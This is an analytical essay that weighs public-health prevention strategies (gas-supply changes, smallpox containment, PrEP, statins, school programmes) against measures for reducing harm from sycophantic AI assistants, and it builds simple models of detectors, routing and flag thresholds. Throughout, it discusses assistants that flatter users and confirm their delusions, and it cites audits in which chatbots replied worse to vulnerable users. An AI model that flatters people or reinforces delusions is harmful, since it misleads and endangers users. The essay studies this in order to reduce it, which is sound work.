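It may be worth copying the gradual approach by reducing an assistant's flattery a little with each update. OpenAI's abrupt switch from GPT-4o to the less warm GPT-5 upset some users, though no one has published a test of whether users would mind a gradual change less.

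### Restricting the means of suicide

In the early 1960s, household gas in Britain contained carbon monoxide and was used in more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales. The industry then changed how it made gas and later switched to natural gas from the North Sea. It made these changes for commercial reasons, so they serve as a natural experiment. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that suicides by gas fell from 2,368 in 1963 to 23 in 1975, while suicides by all methods fell from 5,714 to 3,693.

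Total suicides fell, so people who could no longer use gas did not all switch to another method. Suicides by other methods rose by 324 over the period, so switching offset at most 14% of the fall in gas suicides. Some groups may have switched more than average. For example, Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel (2000), in *Method availability and the prevention of suicide*, found that overdoses partly offset the benefit among younger men.

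A strategy aimed at people at high risk was expanding in the same years. The Samaritans, a charity that listens to people in despair, opened branches across the country. An early comparison of towns with and without a branch suggested that the service had lowered suicide rates, but Jennings, Barraclough and Moss (1978), in *Have the Samaritans lowered the suicide rate?*, matched the towns more carefully and found no effect. The service may still have helped many callers, but it could reach only people who chose to call. The change in the gas supply protected people who told nobody how they felt, including those no doctor would have flagged. It probably worked because many suicidal crises pass, so someone who survives the worst hours may never make another attempt.

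The evidence on painkillers is less clear. In 1998, Britain limited the number of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) tablets shops could sell per pack. Hawton and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, estimated that deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales were 43% lower over the next 11 years than earlier trends implied, or 765 fewer deaths. The estimate barely changed when they allowed for trends in suicide by other methods, so a switch to other methods probably did not cancel the benefit. But Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007) found that deaths from some other drugs, whose packs the law did not change, fell by similar amounts in the early years, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

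Substitution is a serious problem for assistants because a user who misses being flattered can quickly switch to a rival's app. British households had no such option, since every home on the network got the new gas and no competitor sold the old kind. Still, the gas figures suggest that a small obstacle can protect many people who wouldn't look for a way around it. Someone who drifts into a delusion while asking about mathematics wasn't looking for a flattering chatbot and may never think of switching, though a person who already depends on the validation is more likely to.

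### Which of the favorable conditions hold for assistants?

Population-wide measures work well when most cases occur in people without obvious risk factors. Most babies with spina bifida are born into families with no history of it, and many people with hepatitis B had no known risk factor. The diffuse harms of sycophancy also fit this pattern, since experiments have found them in almost every kind of user, but nobody yet knows whether delusions and suicide do.

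The case for acting on everyone is also stronger when it's hard to find the people at risk in time. Many women conceive before they have thought of taking folic acid, and algorithms that predict suicide miss more than half of the people who go on to die. People at risk of severe harm from AI assistants are clearly hard to find in time too, because they are rare among a billion users and the company often learns of the danger only when a delusion is well under way.

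Much of the difference between the successes and the failures comes from how much effort the measures required. People who eat fortified bread get the added nutrient without having to remember anything, whereas programmes that rely on tablets, interviews or referrals lose people at every step. The school programme Youth Aware of Mental Health (YAM) is a partial exception because it worked despite the effort involved, but many English schools found it hard to deliver and didn't deliver it. Making an AI assistant less sycophantic by default requires no effort from users, whereas an optional "candid" setting only helps those who turn it on.

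The measure must also place little burden on each person, because most of the people it affects would never have come to harm. A little folic acid adds almost nothing to the price of flour, and few people can taste the difference when bread contains less salt. Retraining a model also costs little per user when the developer has a billion users. But if the new model is cold or fails to agree with people who are right, every conversation is worse for every user, so the burden stays low only if the developer can reduce sycophancy without overcorrecting.

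## When has targeting people at high risk worked better?

High-risk strategies have worked well where it was easy to tell who was in danger and doctors had an effective treatment or preventive measure to give them. The best-known success is the campaign against smallpox, and a more recent one is HIV prevention in Australia. In heart disease, Rose's own field, better risk scores have made targeting far more competitive than it was in 1985. Two large trials, one of each strategy, found no benefit, and they help explain why the successful programs worked.

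### Smallpox

In 1967, the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox by asking every country to vaccinate at least 80% of its people. The history *Smallpox* reports that this worked in northern countries, which checked the quality of their vaccine and told people to get revaccinated every three years. It failed in the places with the most disease, mainly in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

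Even very high vaccination coverage sometimes failed to stop smallpox. In Central Java, a 1969 survey found that more than 95% of 23 million people had been vaccinated. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* reports that the region still recorded over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among people whom vaccinators had missed. If these roughly one million people lived close together, as seems likely, the virus could keep spreading among them. The WHO then told countries to aim for 100% coverage. But vaccinators raised their totals by repeatedly vaccinating schoolchildren and other easy-to-reach groups, while many people remained unprotected.

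The smallpox campaign in West and Central Africa had five years to stop transmission in 20 countries. After a year and a half, it switched from mass vaccination to surveillance and containment, which meant looking for cases and vaccinating the people around each one. Foege (1998), in *Confronting emerging infections*, recalls that the campaign reached zero cases on time and under budget. William Foege helped to devise the new strategy, so he is not a neutral source, but nobody disputes that smallpox disappeared. The earlier mass vaccination probably helped by leaving fewer people for the virus to infect.

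Containment worked because smallpox was easy to see. *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia's Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977* describes a rash that begins on the face and limbs, so a neighbor could spot a case without medical training. People with smallpox rarely infected anyone before they were visibly ill. Symptoms usually took 10 to 14 days to appear, and vaccination could still protect someone in the first few days after exposure, so the teams had time to act.

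False alarms did little damage in the smallpox campaign because a laboratory could determine whether each person had smallpox. *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* reports that health facilities sent in weekly counts and that the campaign advertised rewards for reporting a confirmed case. In its last years, the campaign collected tens of thousands of specimens from people with "fever and rash". Nearly all of these people must have had something else, because hardly any smallpox was left.

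An assistant's developer has no equivalent of the smallpox rash or the laboratory test. In a transcript, a user who wrongly believes he has founded a new branch of mathematics may look much like a user who is studying mathematics. But a person's risk of smallpox depended less on any lasting trait than on whether someone nearby was ill that week. A company could similarly look for a delusion that has begun to develop in a conversation, whatever the user's medical history.

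### HIV prevention in New South Wales

People can carry HIV for years without looking ill, so health authorities in New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, identified people at high risk by asking about their recent behavior. They offered these people pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a daily pill that protects against catching HIV.

To join the EPIC-NSW study, participants had to report at least one specific risk in the past three months and expect to remain at risk. *Comparison of Trends in Rates of Sexually Transmitted Infections* lists the criteria, which included infectious syphilis, use of crystal methamphetamine, and receptive anal sex without a condom with casual male partners who had or might have HIV.

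Grulich, Guy and colleagues (2018), in *Population-level effectiveness of rapid, targeted, high-coverage roll-out*, followed the first 3,700 participants, whom 21 clinics recruited in eight months. Over a combined 4,100 years of follow-up, two men caught HIV, and neither had been taking the pills as prescribed. *Oral abstracts of the 10th IAS Conference on HIV Science* (2019) gives an expected rate of more than 20 infections per 1,000 people a year, which would have meant over 80 infections in the same follow-up time.

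Diagnoses among men who have sex with men also fell across the state:

| Type of diagnosis | 12 months before the rollout | 12 months after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent infections | 149 | 102 | 31.5% |
| Other infections | 146 | 119 | 18.5% |
| All | 295 | 221 | 25.1% |

The fall in other infections was small enough to be due to chance. We would expect this pattern if PrEP was responsible, because the drug can't prevent an infection a man already has. But the study described in *Expanded HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) implementation in communities in New South Wales* (Zablotska, Selvey and colleagues, 2018) had no control group, so other changes, such as earlier treatment of men with HIV, may explain part of the fall.

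Men in the Australian study readily accepted PrEP, a drug that prevents HIV, whereas hardly any of the pupils flagged by screening in SEYLE, the European school trial, took up treatment. The Kirby Institute's *Continuing declines in HIV diagnoses thanks to successful PrEP rollout in NSW* (2021) reports that demand led the researchers to open the study to everyone eligible, and that they enrolled 9,709 people. A community organization, ACON, ran the outreach. However, HIV rates in the study were slightly higher among men under 25 and those who lived outside the gay areas of inner Sydney.

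*Molecular Epidemiology of HIV-1 Subtype B Reveals Heterogeneous Transmission Risk* used a simulation to estimate the benefit of targeting. Giving PrEP to 15,000 young men who have sex with men prevented 749 infections over five years, compared with 179 when recipients were chosen at random from men who have sex with men of any age. No real program would choose recipients at random, so the comparison is only a benchmark.

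Some of the prevented infections were ones the treated men would have passed on to others. Smallpox containment had the same advantage, since stopping one case also prevented the cases that would have followed. Protecting one user from a delusion rarely protects another, so the case for targeting in an assistant has to rest on how much it helps the people it reaches.

### Heart disease with a better risk score

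Heart disease is a closer parallel because it isn't infectious, and Rose first argued for shifting the whole population in the context of heart disease. In *Revisiting Rose*, Manuel, Lim and colleagues (2006) updated his comparison of that strategy with targeting people at high risk. In Rose's day, doctors prescribed drugs to people whose cholesterol crossed a threshold. By 2006, guidelines combined age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol into an estimate of overall risk, and doctors had statins, which worked better than older drugs and did less harm. Manuel and colleagues used a survey of 6,760 Canadian adults to estimate how many deaths from coronary heart disease each strategy would prevent among people aged 20 to 74.

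| Strategy | Share of people treated | Deaths prevented over 10 years | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower everyone's cholesterol by 2% | Everyone | 5,160 | 42 |
| Statins for people with cholesterol above 6.2 mmol/L | 11.1% | 15,500 | 125 |
| Statins for people at high overall risk | 12.9% | 35,800 | 290 |

The two statin strategies treated nearly the same number of people, but selecting people by overall risk prevented more than twice as many deaths. Two-thirds of those selected this way had cholesterol below the threshold, so screening on cholesterol alone would have missed them. Risk was also more concentrated than we would expect from Rose's argument. More than half of Canadians in this age range had less than a 0.1% chance of dying from coronary heart disease within ten years, and they accounted for only 0.5% of the deaths.

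The statin figures apply only if every patient takes the pills. Manuel and colleagues calculated that if only 16% of patients took them, the overall-risk strategy would prevent as many deaths as the 2% cut in cholesterol. They chose 2% because cholesterol had changed by about that much over ten years in a study of 21 countries. If half of the patients took their statins, the overall-risk strategy would prevent about 17,900 deaths. A country would have to lower average cholesterol by about 7% to match that, assuming the benefit grows in proportion to the cut.

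Zulman, Vijan and colleagues (2008), in *The relative merits of population based and targeted prevention strategies*, included side effects in the comparison. They simulated more than 100 million Americans aged 30 or older with no history of cardiovascular disease. Over five years, a mild public health campaign for everyone prevented 750,000 heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Treating the quarter of people with the highest LDL cholesterol prevented 790,000, and treating the quarter at highest overall risk prevented 1.56 million. A moderately intensive treatment for everyone prevented the most, 1.87 million.

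However, the treatment for everyone had to reach 62 people to prevent one event, compared with 19 for the strategy based on overall risk. That works out to about 116 million people treated instead of 30 million. The program for everyone therefore treated 86 million more people to prevent 310,000 more events, or roughly 280 more people for each additional event prevented. Zulman and colleagues concluded that population-wide prevention is an excellent option if it has almost no adverse effects, but that targeting by overall risk can prevent more illness and death if the treatment does even a little harm. In an assistant, overcorrection would be a harm of this kind.

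Zulman and colleagues also found that a less accurate risk score lost only a modest part of its advantage. This may not hold for an imperfect detector of psychosis or mania, because the score only had to identify a quarter of the population, while the detector has to find fewer than one user in a thousand.

Rose's approach still has defenders. Manuel and colleagues cited an estimate by Emberson and colleagues that lowering cholesterol and blood pressure by 10% across the population would do more good than treating people with statins. Manuel's team objected that the estimate left out people who already had heart disease, who accounted for 35% of the predicted deaths in Canada. They also thought a 10% cut in cholesterol was optimistic, since neither community programs nor large industrial populations had achieved one. They recommended using both strategies rather than choosing between them.

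A 2008 summary of the debate in BPJ, a New Zealand journal for family doctors, adds the argument, on Rose's side, that medication doesn't remove the underlying disease. The epidemiologist Rod Jackson countered that people who have already had a heart attack or stroke are easy to find and usually motivated, yet most weren't getting the right treatment. He thought population-wide measures would have to lower everyone else's risk by about 20%, a "huge challenge" now that the easy gains had been made.

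Much of this dispute is about how far a government can shift an average, and an AI developer can shift an average much further. A 10% fall in a country's average cholesterol would be remarkable, but Anthropic halved sycophancy in its relationship-advice stress test from one model to the next. Nobody has yet measured how much harm such a change prevents.

### Screening and advice in Denmark

A good risk score prevents harm only if an effective treatment follows it. *Effect of screening and lifestyle counselling on incidence of ischaemic heart disease* (Jørgensen, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2014) reports on Inter99, a trial in which the treatment was mostly advice. The trial began in 1999 in the suburbs southwest of Copenhagen.

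*Neighborhood social capital is associated with participation in health checks* describes the trial's design. The researchers randomly chose 13,016 of 61,301 residents, aged about 30 to 60, to invite to a health check. The other 48,285 served as controls. Everyone who came got an estimate of their ten-year risk of heart disease and counseling on habits such as smoking and diet. People at high risk could also attend six group sessions over four to six months.

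Jørgensen and colleagues found no effect on heart disease, stroke or deaths after ten years. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of events in the two groups and equals 1 if the rates are the same, was 0.98 for stroke, 1.01 for the combined endpoint and 1.00 for death from any cause.

Poor attendance was part of the problem. *Hypertension genetic risk score is associated with burden of coronary heart disease* reports that 52% of the people invited came to the first check and 66% of those came back after five years. But attendance doesn't fully explain the result. The confidence interval for the combined endpoint ran from 0.93 to 1.09, so the program might have prevented up to 7% of events among everyone invited. If people who stayed away had about the same risk as those who came, the reduction among those who came would be at most about 13%. The counseling was also fairly light, with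 at most four rounds of examinations and advice in five years.

*Need to combine individual strategies with population-level strategies* (2018), a later analysis of Inter99 data, concludes that broad social policies may be more efficient than treating and counseling people already at high risk. The trial can't support that conclusion because it didn't test any such policy, and its failure doesn't mean that statins would have failed in the same people.

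For assistants, Inter99 is mainly a warning about referrals, because a message encouraging a user to see a doctor is much more like the trial's lifestyle advice than like a vaccine.

### Mindfulness lessons for every pupil

Universal programs can also fail because what they offer is too weak. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training* (Kuyken, Ball and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of MYRIAD, a British trial that randomly assigned 85 schools, with 8,376 pupils aged 11 to 14, to two groups. One group taught ten lessons in mindfulness, which trains people to notice their thoughts and feelings with curiosity and kindness. The other continued its usual social and emotional teaching. A year later, the groups differed by no more than 0.02 standard deviations in risk of depression, behavior or well-being. The researchers had designed the trial to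 detect a difference of 0.2.

Few pupils did the mindfulness homework. Jones, Ball and colleagues (2026) report in *Longer term impact of universal school-based mindfulness training* that 70 to 90% of pupils practiced outside lessons no more than three times. Some found it boring, and some disliked having to notice difficult thoughts.

The lessons may even have slightly harmed the pupils who most needed help. In *School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence*, Montero-Marin, Allwood and colleagues (2022) used pupils' initial mental health and background to identify a high-risk group. After a year, high-risk pupils who had taken the lessons scored 1.47 points worse on a 60-point depression scale than high-risk pupils in the other schools. The researchers considered this difference, about 0.15 standard deviations, too small to matter clinically. They had also run so many tests that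 chance alone could have produced as many significant results.

Jones and colleagues report that the negative effects had disappeared by the two-year follow-up. In the larger of the trial's two cohorts, pupils who had taken the lessons scored one point higher on well-being, although only 42% of that cohort took part because of the pandemic. Jones and colleagues also cite a review in which about 9% of trials of mindfulness and cognitive behavioral therapy in schools reported at least one negative outcome, mostly in particular groups such as pupils who already had difficulties. The lessons may cause harm by drawing attention to distressing thoughts without giving enough help with them, though Jones and colleagues consider the evidence for this weak.

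MYRIAD did not include a program for high-risk pupils alone, so it can't show that targeting would have worked better. The closest equivalent to MYRIAD's program in an assistant would be a notice or short course teaching every user to watch for flattery. Most people could ignore it as easily as the pupils ignored their homework.

### What would targeting need in an assistant?

Targeting can prevent most of a harm only if a small group suffers most of it. Statins could achieve so much in Canada because half of the population was at almost no risk. Severe harm from assistants may be just as concentrated, but nobody has published the figures needed to find out. The more diffuse harms are clearly not concentrated in a small group.

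Targeting requires a cheap, accurate test for finding people at high risk. In New South Wales, a few questions were enough, and men had a reason to answer honestly because a "yes" gave them access to the drug. An assistant can scan messages cheaply, but no company has shown that it can reliably identify users in serious danger, and people with delusions are unlikely to report them as delusions.

Targeting also requires a treatment that works. The smallpox vaccine and PrEP were highly effective, while the Danish advice had no measurable effect. For assistants, no study has yet shown that routing or referrals prevent suicides or psychotic episodes.

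Even a good treatment fails if people refuse it or drop out, as the statin calculations show. Routing largely avoids this problem, although people who notice the switch may resent it or leave for another assistant. Referrals and Trusted Contact are much more vulnerable to it because they need the user's cooperation.

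## How do the two strategies compare in numbers for assistants?

Nobody has measured how much harm either strategy prevents in an assistant. A simple model can still show how effective each strategy must be to prevent more harm than the other, and which missing figures matter most. Inputs without a cited source are illustrative guesses, and readers can replace any they find implausible.

### A simple model

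Suppose a population-wide measure prevents a share $e$ of all harm of a certain kind. A high-risk measure prevents a share

$$q \times s \times a \times h$$

Here $q$ is the share of the harm that falls on the target group, and $s$ is the detector's sensitivity. The measure reaches a share $a$ of flagged users and prevents a share $h$ of the harm they would otherwise suffer.

Manuel, Rosella and colleagues (2013), in *Effectiveness of Community-Wide and Individual High-Risk Strategies to Prevent Diabetes*, did a similar calculation for Ontario, where 4.7% of adults were expected to develop diabetes within five years. For each person, they multiplied the risk of diabetes by the efficacy of treatment and the chance of receiving treatment. To prevent a tenth of new cases, the province would have had to lower everyone's BMI by 3.5%, counsel the 4.5% of adults at highest risk, or give drugs to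 the 9.2% at highest risk. None of these would have been easy. Few places had lowered average BMI, and the drug option required 65% of high-risk people to take the pills.

For assistants, the two cases below differ only in how concentrated the harm is.

| Illustrative input | Acute harm | Diffuse harm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harm in the target group ($q$) | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Sensitivity ($s$) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
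| Share of flagged users reached ($a$) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Effect on those reached ($h$) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Share of all harm prevented** | **20%** | **1.7%** |

The last row also gives the break-even values for $e$. A less sycophantic default beats the high-risk measure on acute harm if it prevents more than 20% of that harm, and on diffuse harm if it prevents more than 1.7%. If a developer halved sycophancy across all conversations, as Anthropic did in its stress test on relationship advice, even a weak link between sycophancy and diffuse harm would put the default above the 1.7% threshold. Whether halving sycophancy would prevent more than 20% of acute harm is far from certain, though it is possible.

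The weakest step limits how much the high-risk measure can achieve. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time in the acute case, with values guided by results from earlier sections where possible.

| Change to the acute case | Share of harm prevented |
|---|---|
| No change | 20% |
| Sensitivity of 0.5 (algorithms that predict suicide do slightly worse) | 14% |
| Reach of 0.1 (about 15 of 149 referred pupils in the SEYLE trial took up treatment) | 2.5% |
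| Reach of 1 (a router that needs no cooperation) | 25% |
| Effect of 0.2 (a response that seldom works) | 7% |

Preventing half of all acute harm would require sensitivity, reach and effect to each be about 94%. *On the utilization of polygenic risk scores for therapeutic targeting* finds a similar limit for genetic risk scores. For a rare disease, giving a highly effective treatment to the 5 to 20% of people at highest genetic risk could prevent a fifth to a third of cases, but preventing half would require better predictors than medicine has.

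The effect $h$ is especially hard to guess because, as *The High-benefit Approach* points out, the people at highest risk are not always those who benefit from treatment. A user who is certain that the government is watching him may take a cautious reply as further proof, while someone who has only begun to wonder might listen. A detector that mostly finds users who are already certain could have excellent sensitivity and still prevent little harm.

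The ranking of the two strategies can also flip between two diseases that share a risk factor. Brown, Hockey and Dobson, in *Rose revisited*, used eight years of data on 13,716 middle-aged Australian women to estimate what weight loss would do. Lowering every woman's BMI by one unit would prevent 10.3% of new hypertension and 13.4% of new diabetes. Lowering it by three units in only the heaviest fifth would prevent 7.3% of hypertension and 16.8% of diabetes. Targeting does better for diabetes because the risk rises much more steeply at high weights. (It also requires less weight loss, an average of 0.6 units per woman instead of one, so the comparison is slightly unfair to it.)

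### What if a company uses both?

A company doesn't have to choose. If the default prevents a share $e$ of the harm and the high-risk measure then acts on what remains, together they prevent

$$e + (1-e)\,q\,s\,a\,h$$

When $e$ is 0.2, this comes to about 36% of acute harm, nearly twice what either strategy prevents alone. For diffuse harm, the total is 21%, barely more than the 20% the default prevents alone.

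The formula assumes the two measures work independently, meaning the default prevents the same share of harm in every group and doesn't change how well the detector or the response works. If the default helps only people outside the target group, the two measures never prevent the same case and the total rises to 40%. If both mostly help the same people, such as users whose delusions are still weak, the total could be as low as 20%.

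Improving the default could also make the high-risk measure less effective. $s$ may fall because the remaining sycophancy is harder to detect, and $h$ may fall because routing offers less improvement over the default. It would be worse if vulnerable users left for a more flattering rival, where neither measure could protect them.

### What does a small shift do to the extremes?

The value of $e$ for acute harm depends on how much a change in average risk affects the worst cases. Suppose users' risk follows a bell curve and severe harm begins three standard deviations above the average. About 0.135% of users, or 1.35 million in a billion, would be beyond that point. If a less sycophantic default lowered everyone's risk by a quarter of a standard deviation, the share would fall to 0.058%, or 57% fewer severe cases.

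The same shift reduces the number of people more than one standard deviation above the average by 33%, and the number more than two above it by 46%. The proportional reduction is larger further from the average because the curve thins out so quickly. Under this model, a population-wide measure is proportionally most effective against the harms for which targeting seems appropriate.

But the result depends on everyone shifting by the same amount. Suppose 1% of users are vulnerable and have their own bell curve, centered three standard deviations above everyone else's. The default still moves the other 99% down by a quarter of a standard deviation but does nothing for the vulnerable group, perhaps because the assistant still confirms delusions when a user insists enough.

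| Where severe harm begins | Fall in severe cases: one population | Fall: mixed, vulnerable users don't move | Fall: mixed, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 57% | 12% | 28% |
| 4 standard deviations | 66% | 1% | 34% |

At the higher cutoff, nearly all the severe cases come from the vulnerable group, so the gain nearly disappears if that group's risk does not fall. The developer would not see this in its overall figures, because average risk would fall by 0.2475 standard deviations instead of 0.25, a difference that no realistic test could detect.

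The studies of body weight described earlier give further reason to take the mixed case seriously, because weight did not always shift across the whole population. *Change in the Body Mass Index Distribution for Women* reports that in 37 low- and middle-income countries, thin women gained little weight while heavier women gained more. *The Idea of Uniform Change* (Razak, Davey Smith and Subramanian, 2016) used similar evidence to question whether populations change as coherent wholes.

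Vulnerable users may also get worse replies than other people. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) simulated users with depression, mania or psychosis, and psychologically healthy users with similar conversational aims. The chatbots' replies to the vulnerable users were significantly more concerning. But DelusionEval found that less sycophantic models generally showed less delusional behavior, so harms to the two groups probably rise and fall together to some extent.

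### When is a flag worth its cost?

The model so far includes only the harm prevented. If one user in 10,000 suffers acute harm in a year and each strategy prevents a fifth of these cases, the default changes the assistant for 50,000 people to prevent one case. A detector that flags 1% of users changes it for 500. If the change is harmless, the difference hardly matters, but if it makes the assistant colder or less useful, the default does so for a hundred times as many people. Zulman and colleagues found the same sensitivity to small side effects in heart disease.

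Cost per person matters as well. Ahern, Jones and colleagues (2008) simulated both strategies for blood pressure. Cheap population-wide measures were the most cost-effective, but some targeted treatments prevented more cases in total when doctors set a low threshold for treatment.

A company can set its own threshold for flagging by comparing two quantities. Let $B$ be the benefit of a correct flag and $C$ the cost of a false one. If a user has a probability $p$ of coming to harm, flagging is worthwhile when $pB$ is greater than $(1-p)C$, which means when

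$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

Pauker and Kassirer derived an equivalent rule for medical treatment in 1975, as *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains. Doctors already reason roughly this way. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria when it isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want to be almost certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

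An assistant should have a lower threshold for giving a more careful reply than for alerting a parent. A more careful reply does very little harm to a wrongly flagged user, but an alert could start a family argument and discourage a teenager from confiding in anyone again. The ratios in this table are illustrative.

| Response to a flag | Benefit of a correct flag compared with cost of a false one | Flag if the probability exceeds |
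|---|---|---|
| A more careful reply | 100 to 1 | 1% |
| A human reviewer reads the conversation | 10 to 1 | 9% |
| An alert to a parent | 2 to 1 | 33% |

At 99% specificity, only 6% of the hypothetical psychosis detector's flags would be correct. By these ratios, that would justify a more careful reply but neither of the other responses. At 99.9% specificity, 39% would be correct, enough to justify all three. These percentages are averages, and users who barely qualify for a flag are less likely to be in danger than the typical flagged user, so a company should apply the threshold to each user's own estimated risk.

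The rule also works backward, from a person's threshold to how they weigh the two errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He must regard a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If a company published the probability at which it alerts parents, outsiders could work out how it weighs a missed crisis against a false alarm.

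Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the usual formula can count the same outcome twice when the prediction is of a future event, such as a suicide attempt, rather than a condition the user already has. They instead divide the treatment's harm, measured relative to the event's harm, by the share of events it prevents, and consider treatment worthwhile when the risk of the event is higher than the result. If a careful reply did a thousandth as much harm as the event and prevented 60% of such events, it would be worthwhile above a risk of 0.17%. If it prevented only 20%, the threshold would rise to 0.5%, and if it prevented none, it would not be worthwhile even with a perfectly accurate detector.

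Their version of the formula also accounts for how much the patient minds the harms of treatment. Some users would mind a stranger reading their messages far more than others would, but a developer normally sets one threshold for all users.

### Prevention in tiers

Public health has a standard way to match a measure's burden to its recipients' risk. *An Operational Classification of Disease Prevention* (Gordon, 1983) divides preventive measures into three classes. Universal measures, such as seat belts, are worthwhile for everyone. Selective measures, such as flu vaccination for the elderly, suit groups with above-average risk. Indicated measures are for individuals found on examination to have a warning sign, such as high blood pressure.

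The Institute of Medicine's *Reducing Risks for Mental Disorders* (1994) adapted the scheme to mental health and described how much cost and risk each tier can justify. Existing measures in assistants fit the scheme fairly well.

| Tier | Who receives it | Acceptable burden | Examples in assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Everyone | Low cost per person and low risk | A less sycophantic default |
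| Selective | A group at higher risk | Moderate cost, little or no harm | Restrictions on accounts that probably belong to teenagers |
| Indicated | Individuals with early signs of trouble | Possibly high cost and some risk | Routing, safety summaries, alerts to a parent or Trusted Contact |

Measures can move between tiers. Gordon observed that indicated measures usually carry some risk and expense, since otherwise it would make sense to offer them more widely. Likewise, if the more careful model is just as pleasant and costs little more to run, a company has no good reason to route only flagged users to it. OpenAI did something similar in October 2025 when it trained its default model to handle signs of psychosis better, which protected people the router might have missed.

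The Institute of Medicine reserved the word "prevention" for action before a disorder begins. A user in the middle of a psychotic episode needs treatment, which an assistant can encourage but not provide. The Institute also warned that professionals who dislike labeling people might offer early intervention to someone who is already ill. A company that is reluctant to treat its users as patients could make the same mistake by giving a gentler reply to someone who urgently needs a doctor.

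Tiers still require someone to draw lines between groups. Michael Marmot proposed a more gradual approach in his 2010 review of health inequalities in England. Health there worsens step by step from the richest to the poorest, so a program for only the very poorest would miss most of the problem. He called for action that covers everyone but becomes more intensive as disadvantage increases, and named this proportionate universalism.

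An assistant could apply the same principle to risk. It would be candid with everyone and gradually become more careful as warning signs accumulate, for example by checking a user's grand theory more skeptically if the user has had several sleepless nights. A small error in judging the user's risk would then cause only a small error in the response. With a single cutoff, the assistant would respond quite differently to two nearly identical users who fell on opposite sides of it.

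A third scenario from Brown and colleagues suggests how much targeting could gain. They modeled a loss of two BMI units in the heavier half of the women, which takes the same total weight loss as one unit for everyone. In the model, targeting prevented 23% of new diabetes, compared with 13.4% when everyone lost one unit, and 12.3% of new hypertension, compared with 10.3%. But scales can identify the heavier half almost perfectly, and no one has an equally good measure of risk from sycophancy.

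### Which inputs has anyone measured?

Reach is the best-understood input. It should be close to 1 for routing but could be very low for advice to seek help. Developers have measured how far they can reduce sycophancy but not how much harm this prevents, so $e$ remains a guess.

There is no direct estimate of $q$ either. For the 2% of Claude conversations with a moderately or severely vulnerable user to account for 60% of acute harm, they would have to be about 70 times as risky as the rest. To account for 5% of diffuse harm, they would have to be only 2.5 times as risky. Vulnerability may also not be the best way to define the target group, because Sharma and colleagues found that actual distortion was most strongly associated with emotional attachment to the assistant and with treating it as an authority.

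In the same study, the first screening step kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of trouble, which gives some indication of sensitivity. More than 95% of the final ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. This is encouraging, but an error of one level can turn a severe case into a moderate one. Agreement with human raters also doesn't show how many of the users who later came to harm would have been flagged.

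The biggest gap in the evidence is the effect $h$. OpenAI has shown that its replies to people in crisis improved, but not that those people fared better as a result. Estimates of the harm from false flags are also guesses, although a company could learn a good deal by asking users it had wrongly flagged.

A single large trial could supply most of these numbers. A company would randomly assign consenting users to the usual assistant, a less sycophantic default, an added measure for high-risk users, or both measures. Everyone would keep the existing crisis protections. The detector would run silently in all four groups, so researchers could check how many of the users who came to harm it had flagged. Comparing the groups would show how much harm each measure prevents and whether their combined effect matches the formula.

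For diffuse harm, the trial could be fairly small, with about 12,600 people giving it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in, say, loneliness. Acute harm is much harder to study. If it affected one user in 10,000 a year, detecting a 20% reduction would take about seven million people, and testing whether the two measures work independently would take far more. A company with a billion users could recruit that many, but transcripts don't reliably record hospital admissions or deaths. Researchers would need permission to check participants' medical records, and people who are becoming paranoid may be the least likely to give it.
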